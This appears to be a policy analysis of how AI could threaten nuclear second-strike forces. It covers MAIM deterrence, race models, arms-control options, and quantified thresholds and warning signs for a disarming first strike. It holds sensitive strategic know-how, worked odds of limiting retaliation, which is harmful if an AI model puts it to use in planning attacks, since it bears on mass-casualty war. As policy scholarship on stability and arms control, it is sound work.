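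IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks down the argument that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone into three premises, including that China would sabotage American projects to avoid losing its power and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only 34 per cent. IAPS also separates the claim that MAIM already describes the world from the claim that governments should try to strengthen it. States might well sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

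In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM would fail as a deterrent. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious level of progress would show when to attack. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what Mazarr and two colleagues have called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

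Mazarr also thinks the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

His point about hundreds of targets applies more strongly to bombing than to cyberattacks, since a few well-placed hackers might ruin an important training run. But secret sabotage can deter a state only if that state knows sabotage is likely, and the sabotage probably causes delay rather than permanent damage. The lack of a threshold is a harder problem, because a government might strike early and start a war over an AI that was never going to threaten its submarines, or wait for proof and possibly act too late.

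### Surviving the transition

RAND researchers have also suggested ways to make attacks less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. Being able to absorb a setback would give it less reason to panic if a rival got ahead. They take inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War.

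Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits there is too little trust for the promise to work alone. He also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI and much stronger protection of infrastructure.

Both strategies conflict with MAIM over data centres. Under MAIM, rivals feel safer because they could stop a dangerous project. If the United States hid, dispersed and hardened its data centres, as Mazarr recommends, China would find it harder to attack them and start a war, but it would also lose a way to stop an American breakthrough. Resilience is the better policy if AI brings military advantages slowly, as Mazarr expects, because each side has time to respond. If a breakthrough could let one side disarm its rival within months, protecting the project that might produce it could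 frighten the rival into acting sooner.

AI research had sped up considerably by late 2026, which makes Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress less plausible for software. It remains more plausible for satellites, missiles and interceptors, which a state still has to build. Changing patrols and deploying decoys would help whether progress is gradual or fast, because a state with safer second-strike forces has less to fear from a rival's data centres.

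### Whether rivals are trapped in a race

Two models of the AI race lead to different conclusions about cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse.

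In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone but will race if it expects the other to. The table uses invented payoffs to show the difference.

| One state's payoff | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
| It races, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
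| It races, trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state always scores one point more by racing than by showing restraint, so inspections and reassurance would not change its choice. In the trust dilemma they could, because restraint is the better choice if the state believes there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will also show restraint.

Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worth less than it seems, because a race raises the risk of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They also argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have the most reason to go to war to stop it. Root similarly finds that cooperation to limit the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible when he adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse and misaligned AI. A government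 cannot learn from either model how large these risks are, and a leader who thinks they are small would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

### Preventive war

A state that expects to lose its second strike might attack while it still has one. Brundage warns that it could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". But attacking early would not make it safe, because the leading state could still retaliate with its own submarines and inflict the destruction that the attacker feared.

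A limited attack on a laboratory, chip factory or satellite constellation is easier to imagine. The attacker might hope its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons, but it could not be sure how the rival would interpret the strike or where the fighting would stop.

The more likely danger, as Fearon argues, is a crisis in which both sides are tempted to strike first. War games suggest that access to an opponent's command system could increase that temptation. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, ran crisis games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Players do not face real deaths, so these percentages are not reliable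 forecasts, but they cast doubt on the idea that an untested cyber weapon would always make leaders cautious.

### What rivals could agree to limit

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, sets out three kinds of agreement in *The Standstill Conundrum*. States could promise not to target one another's second-strike forces, which she calls giving them sanctuary. They could make their behaviour more predictable by exchanging information and setting up secure links between leaders. Or they could limit particular technologies and weapons, although she admits the history of controlling technology is not encouraging.

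A promise not to target something is almost impossible to verify, because an attacker can give its missiles new targets within minutes. A stronger agreement would bar foreign navies from hunting missile submarines in certain areas of sea. But if those areas were small, a navy that broke the agreement would know where to search. In Stefanick's example, the hunters needed about 180 days to be 95 per cent sure of finding a given submarine, and they would need only 18 days in an area a tenth of the size.

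Sanctuaries would also benefit some countries more than others. The United States would give up the ability to hunt its rivals' submarines there in exchange for protection it may not need, since its own submarines rely on the open ocean. The US Navy would probably refuse to stay out of waters near China because it would want to operate there in a war over Taiwan. China might object to any rule that let foreigners inspect its patrol areas.

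A cap on interceptors is easier to check, because other countries can count satellites. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 200 interceptors each and banned interceptors in orbit. Lamb and Grego estimate that 2,000 orbiting interceptors could engage about five liquid-fuel missiles from North Korea but could not reliably engage even one solid-fuel missile from Russia or China. A future treaty might set a limit near that number, which would let the United States keep some defence against a small power without threatening the larger ones. But a country that could replace 20,000 interceptors a year could build 2,000 more in about five weeks, so the treaty would also have to limit factories and launches.

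Sensors are harder to limit because companies and governments use radar satellites for mapping, farming and disaster relief. A cap on the number of satellites would also not cover the software that searches their images. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to see a state's most valuable secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by using distinct hardware. This might work for products that companies sell to armed forces, but a state secretly analysing sonar recordings would have little reason to make its software recognisable.

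Gottemoeller hopes the sensors that threaten nuclear forces will also make agreements easier to monitor. Cold War treaties banned interference with the satellites that each side used to check compliance, and she suggests extending this rule to newer sensors. But a state that protected its mobile missiles by jamming its rival's satellites would then have to stop, while the rival kept the satellites that could find the missiles.

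If the main nuclear powers all lost the ability to hide their forces at the same time, as Gottemoeller expects, they would share an interest in restraint. A large AI lead for one state would remove much of that interest. A government that thought it would soon be able to limit a rival's retaliation would be reluctant to give up that capability, especially if it expected the rival to cheat. The weaker state would have more to gain from a treaty but might still refuse inspections because they could reveal targets to the stronger state.

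## What evidence would show that the threshold had been crossed

Governments could negotiate limits on sensors and interceptors for years without agreeing on how close any state was to being able to carry out a disarming strike. To test whether a state could confidently strike first and keep retaliation within acceptable limits, an analyst has to specify how confident the state must be, how much retaliation it would accept, and what the rival's forces are doing at the time.

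### Putting numbers on the threshold

One testable version is that a state has crossed the threshold against a particular rival when

*P*(*L* ≤ *k*) ≥ *C*.

*L* is the number of warheads that land in retaliation, *k* is the most the attacker's leaders would accept, and *C* is the confidence they require. The inequality must hold for a stated period, against a rival at a stated level of alert.

Pimpale lists the target's alert level among the factors that limit a disarming strike. A state that wants to use the capability as a threat must be able to strike after its rival has dispersed its forces, because the threat would prompt the rival to disperse them. The capability must also last through a crisis, perhaps for months. Because a surviving submarine can wait to retaliate, *L* has to include warheads that arrive weeks after the attack.

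Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's total, and that all of them are ready to fire, which China's are not. A strike that destroys 95 per cent leaves 30. If missile defences stop each of those with a probability of 0.8, six land on average. More generally, if *S* warheads survive and the defence stops each one independently with probability *m*, the chance that exactly *j* land is

(*S*! / (*j*! (*S* − *j*)!)) × (1 − *m*)^*j* × *m*^(*S* − *j*).

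Adding up these chances from *j* = 0 to *j* = *k* gives *P*(*L* ≤ *k*). In the example, the chance that none lands is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance is about 4 per cent that two or fewer land and about 97 per cent that ten or fewer do. These forces would therefore be nearly good enough for a leader who could accept ten hits, but useless to one who could accept none.

| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Chance of stopping each | Average number landing | Chance that none lands | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of ten or fewer |
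|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 80% | 12 | Under 0.001% | 0.02% | 32% |
| 95% | 30 | 80% | 6 | 0.1% | 4% | 97% |
| 95% | 30 | 95% | 1.5 | 21% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 6 | 80% | 1.2 | 26% | 90% | 100% |
| 99% | 6 | 95% | 0.3 | 74% | 99.8% | 100% |

Small errors in the inputs change the result greatly. If defences stop 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, a strike that destroys 95 per cent of the warheads leaves a 97 per cent chance that ten or fewer land. If the strike destroys only 90 per cent, that chance falls to 32 per cent. An attacker that wanted to be 90 per cent confident that ten or fewer would land would have to be sure of destroying at least 94 per cent.

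Weapons also tend to survive or be destroyed in groups. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy everything except one submarine with 60 warheads, which it has an even chance of finding. On average 30 warheads still survive, but the chance that none lands is now 50 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the chance that ten or fewer land is 66 per cent instead of 97 per cent. A claim that a strike would destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal on average is therefore not enough to show whether a state has crossed the threshold.

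*Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) estimates the results of an American strike on the roughly 20 silos for China's DF-5 missile, assuming the United States knew where they all were. It gives a 55 to 95 per cent chance that no missile would survive, at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than one would, and near certainty that no more than two would. If the United States could detect which of its own missiles had failed and quickly launch replacements, the chance that no Chinese missile would survive rises to 90 per cent or more.

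### Where to set the limit

Glaser and Fetter also had to decide how much damage was too much, so they used a range and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own numbers. The lower end of the range is ten medium-sized warheads hitting ten cities. Glaser and Fetter estimate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

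The upper end is 40 equivalent megatons, enough to kill about 20 per cent of Americans. Equivalent megatons are used because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. By the usual formula, 40 equivalent megatons correspond to about 70 warheads of 425 kilotons each. At that limit, the strike in the example would succeed without missile defence, because only 30 warheads survive it.

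The upper figure comes from a standard that US defence secretary Robert McNamara set in the early 1960s. He defined "assured destruction" as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, which would take about 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter explain that he settled on this number mostly because each further warhead would add little damage. It was not an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Later estimates that included fires found that 70 one-megaton warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population.

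Both ends of the range assume a leader who already expects a massive attack and hopes to make it smaller. A leader deciding whether to start a war would accept far less damage. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, wrote that bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on a city in one's own country would be "a catastrophic blunder". The same state, with the same forces, might therefore be below the threshold in peacetime and above it in a severe crisis.

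The confidence a leader requires depends on the stakes as well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

*π* is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the loss from attacking whether or not the strike succeeds. With invented values of 100 for *D* and 1 for *I*, a strike with an even chance of success would need to bring a gain of 102. The required gain falls to about 12 at 90 per cent and about 2 at 99 per cent. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, so a leader who expected the rival to attack first would need a smaller gain.

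### Whose confidence counts

Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, approaches the same problem from the defender's side, asking "how uncertain is enough?" He defines first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. For an attacker that would not accept even one retaliatory warhead, this probability is one minus its confidence that its first strike would succeed.

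His example is China. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. The difference was the DF-3, a liquid-fuelled missile that needed four hours of preparation before launch. China had only about 25, but it could move and hide them.

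China's leaders were much less confident than their rivals that China could retaliate. Few of their missile units could launch without outside technicians. Until about 1980, the force could not operate its missiles for half of each year, because veterans had left and new recruits were still in training. Chinese leaders did not begin to say they could retaliate until the mid-1980s, about ten years after their rivals had concluded that they could.

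Wu attributes the gap to caution, since planners who cannot see whether a missile unit works tend to assume it does. If Soviet planners had known about the missing technicians, they might have been much more confident in a first strike. AI could remove this kind of protection by working out from radio traffic, deliveries and training records which units could fire. An attacker might then cross the threshold without locating any more missiles.

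The Chinese case also suggests that an exchange model in which a strike usually succeeds is weak evidence that the attacker's leaders would count on success. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in all three cases. Glaser and Fetter think the United States could until recently destroy the vast majority of China's strategic weapons, although it had never set out to acquire that ability. Yet the United States did not attack, and China did not start deferring to American demands. Neither fact proves much, because the United States had little reason to attack China in those years.

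### A graded set of signs

Nobody seems to have published a list of warning signs for this threshold. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, but such AI could arrive long before or long after anyone can use AI to find a submarine. The table combines the conditions that believers and sceptics name. Its grades and lead times are rough judgements.

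| Sign, and its weight on its own | What it can show | False positives | False negatives | Who could see it, and how early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory detection claims (very weak) | A method might work | Favourable simulations, propaganda | Secret research | Anyone, perhaps a decade ahead |
| Repeated tracking in exercises (strong) | The method works on real forces | A rival that is saving its best countermeasures | Secret tracking | The tracking state, and sometimes its rival, years ahead |
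| Sensors and interceptors fielded at scale (moderate) | The attacker has the capacity | Civilian uses, defence of home waters | Disguised satellites, better software | Other governments and satellite companies, two to five years ahead |
| Links from sensors to weapons (strong if also nuclear) | A sighting can lead to a strike in time | Systems for hitting tanks and ships | Closed networks | Intelligence agencies, months to years ahead |
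| Changes in doctrine and training (moderate) | Commanders expect to rely on it | Bluster, rivalry between services | Secret war plans | Insiders and spies, with little notice |
| Costly changes in a rival's deployments (weak) | The rival feels exposed | Mistaken fear, other motives | A rival that has not noticed | Satellite analysts, often late |

How far a sign should move an estimate depends on how many times more likely it is to appear if a crossing is near than if it is not. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a crossing is near at 2 per cent. If a striking laboratory claim would appear 90 per cent of the time when a crossing was near and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 3 per cent. Reliable news that a navy had followed every rival submarine for a year might appear 50 per cent of the time when a crossing was near and only 2 per cent of the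 time when it was not, which would raise the estimate from 2 per cent to about 34 per cent.

Researchers at the Australian National University applied a formal version of this method to submarine detection in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). According to ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, they used Intelfuze, a program popular with intelligence analysts that produces probabilities others can check and update. The program put the chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s at 75 per cent or more in most circumstances. *Transparent Oceans?* found that better ways of hiding submarines would lower the judgement only from "very likely" to "likely". The method suits a problem with so little data, though the program's results depend on the judgements its users enter. Even if navies could usually detect submarines, they would still be well short of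 being able to destroy a whole fleet at once.

Net assessment provides a further check. Analysts use it to study how two sides' forces would perform against each other, including the effects of their training and habits, whereas an ordinary comparison counts each side's weapons separately. Andrew Marshall, the RAND analyst, later ran the Pentagon office that specialised in it. For each sign in the table, analysts using this method would ask what the rival would do next.

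### From a claim to a working system

A Chinese claim that AI could cut submarines' survival rate to 5 per cent shows why laboratory results deserve little weight. The system, which the South China Morning Post described in 2025, would combine readings from several sources, including sonar buoys that helicopters drop into the sea. Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* reports that the figure came from simulations, in which a submarine can use only the tactics the programmers thought of. The helicopters would also have to know roughly where to search. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the announcement may be psychological warfare.

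The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes earlier fits of "transparent oceans anxiety" in Western writing of the 1970s and 1980s, a fear that was partly impossible to disprove. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a "hype period", when people overestimate how well a technology works, which may be followed by a "trust gap", when they underestimate it. After several false alarms, analysts could dismiss a claim that was true.

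Repeated tracking is much better evidence, but it takes a long time to gather. A navy could check its tracking by comparing the submarines it was following with satellite photographs of those in port. To be 95 per cent sure that it could follow at least 99 per cent of patrols, it would need about 300 successes in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. If its rival made 20 patrols a year, that would take 15 years, by which time the rival might have new submarines. A run of 29 successes would take only about a year and a half, but the navy could then be 95 per cent sure only of following at least about 90 per cent of patrols.

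Fielded hardware is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Erickson (2026) describes a Chinese network of seabed sensors, underwater drones, surveillance ships and patrol aircraft, and a rapidly growing stock of gliders and large drones. Much of it draws on civilian shipbuilding and ocean research. But he also says that China's undersea forces are still mainly meant to attack surface ships. If new sensors protect home waters first, as Stefanick expects, American intelligence could study them near their owners' coasts before they could threaten anyone in mid-ocean.

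Pimpale suggests that a state might disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, though the disguise would have to fool other states for as long as the satellites were up.

Tracking and hardware are much more alarming once they are connected to weapons. If satellites in an exercise repeatedly guided missiles onto moving vehicles within a few minutes of each sighting, that would show that the attacker could use what it saw. However, armed forces want the same speed against tanks and ships, and American and Israeli forces hunted Iranian launchers this way in 2026 without any nuclear purpose. Exercises that involved nuclear crews, or in which forces practised hitting dozens of scattered targets at once, would be stronger evidence.

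Changes in doctrine show whether commanders intend to rely on a capability, but public statements are often vague. Stefanick notes that top-level American strategy documents called for threatening missile submarines in the 1980s but no longer do, although individual statements have come close. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". He could have meant hunting the submarines, shooting down their missiles, or both. If armed forces revise doctrine as slowly as Winter-Levy expects, a state that had the technology would need time to retrain and rewrite its plans, which would give other governments some time to notice.

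### Software that leaves no outward sign

A better model for searching old recordings, unlike a new sensor network, may leave no visible sign for satellites to photograph. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says such an advance could open larger windows of vulnerability than an industrial build-up would.

The whole-arsenal calculation shows that this danger is limited. Software cannot stop a missile in flight, so without effective defences, a strike on 600 warheads has to destroy at least 590 for ten or fewer to land, and at least 598 for two or fewer. A secret advance in analysis would therefore have to work almost perfectly against every part of the arsenal. Combined with interceptors, it could succeed with less than that, but other countries would see the interceptors.

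This arithmetic protects small arsenals much less. A rival that learned to find the one submarine Britain usually has on patrol might cross the threshold against Britain with weapons it already had, though it would still have to worry about Britain's allies.

A threatened state could look for indirect signs, such as foreign attack submarines repeatedly appearing near its patrol areas after only short searches, or a rival suddenly putting great effort into collecting and storing old sonar data. These signs are faint, and a careful attacker would avoid creating them.

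Testing its own forces would give the threatened state an earlier warning. It could give the best AI it had access to recordings of its submarines and images of its launchers, and see whether the AI could find them. If that AI was seven months behind the leader's, a failure to find any of them would show, at best, that the leader could not have found them seven months earlier. The state would also lack its rival's recordings, which might include sounds it had never captured. A success would be more useful, because it would reveal a weakness the state could start to fix.

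States could also try to reassure one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes guarantees, built into AI hardware, that a state's AI development will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Such guarantees would be hard to define, because software that picks submarines out of ocean noise may look much like software that tracks whales. It might also run on too few chips for the scheme to cover.

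Pimpale suggests letting AI systems inspect secret work and then erasing their memories, with help from closely supervised human inspectors from the weaker state. He wants to solve the problem of negotiating over capabilities that lose their value as soon as a rival learns of them. But the weaker state would have to trust the inspecting AI, and the stronger state would be much better at tampering with it.

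### Why rivals' behaviour is ambiguous

If a state suddenly moved its submarines, doubled its warheads or put its missiles on higher alert, outsiders might infer that it had discovered it was vulnerable. That inference is hard to make, as the dispute over China's build-up shows. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington research organisation that favours military restraint, thinks China is probably trying to secure its second strike and avoid American coercion over Taiwan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) describes a move beyond a minimal deterrent that would make China a nuclear peer of the United States in quality. A force that can survive an attack would serve either purpose.

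A state may fear for its second strike for reasons other than AI. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American military programmes could press China to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning. AI hardly figured in that debate, so China's later build-up is weak evidence of an AI breakthrough. Quieter submarines are no clearer a sign. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* describes two decades of gradual improvements to one class of Chinese attack submarine, apparently including machinery that rests on airbags, and a navy would want such improvements whether or not its rival had better software.

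SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) and Pimpale both warn that fear of AI can change behaviour before the AI works. A rival's expansion of its forces may therefore be weak evidence that a crossing is near. If the rival had an 80 per cent chance of expanding when a crossing was near and a 70 per cent chance when it was not, the expansion would raise the estimated probability of a near crossing from 2 per cent to only about 2.3 per cent.

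It would be more informative if a navy abruptly changed every patrol route, or if an army stopped using its radios within weeks of a spy's arrest, because either would be responding to something specific. The change would mean more if it was expensive, harmed the state's other military plans, and had not been foreshadowed in any budget or exercise. A government that began handing launch decisions to machines might also be losing faith in its forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

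A rival's calm proves even less. The rival may have good reason to feel safe, or it may not know that its forces can be tracked. It may also know this and hide that knowledge while it prepares a remedy, as the Soviet Union did after the Walker spy ring revealed that the United States was tracking its forces.

### What would count against a crossing

A lack of hardware can be strong evidence that a state has not crossed the threshold. If its leaders would accept being hit by only one or two warheads in retaliation, and its rival has hundreds on several kinds of launcher, the state almost certainly needs large missile defences. If it has only dozens of interceptors, and they have never been tested against realistic decoys, good AI in other areas is unlikely to compensate. The evidence is weaker if the leaders would accept dozens of warheads, or if the rival depends on a single submarine.

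Failed trials would also be hard to dismiss. A navy could test its best analysts and software against its own submarines, withholding their locations and letting the crews use decoys and jamming. If the hunters lost track of the submarine on three of 60 patrols, their success rate would be 95 per cent, which gives only about a 77 per cent chance of following five submarines at once. A government might keep such results secret, but they would at least restrain its own leaders. The navy would have to allow for any differences in noise between its own submarines and the rival's.

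Ocean measurements can also be evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. *Climate Change and Military Power* found that warming is shortening the distance at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it studied. Better software would have to make up this loss before it produced any net gain in range. Sanchez's finding that AI improves passive sonar only gradually is also evidence against a crossing. Either result could become outdated if someone found a different way to detect submarines, so both are better evidence about the next few years than about the 2040s.

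A claim that the threshold has been crossed should also be rejected if it depends on one generous assumption. In 1983, according to Pimpale, a secret American study indicated that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The study made generous assumptions, and submarines would have survived the attack. An analyst can test a modern claim by lowering the share of weapons destroyed by a few percentage points, assuming that the missile defence fails one time in ten, or assuming that the rival is on alert. In the 600-warhead example, the attacker is 97 per cent confident that ten or fewer warheads will land. A one in ten chance that decoys defeat the defence completely would cut that confidence to 88 per cent.
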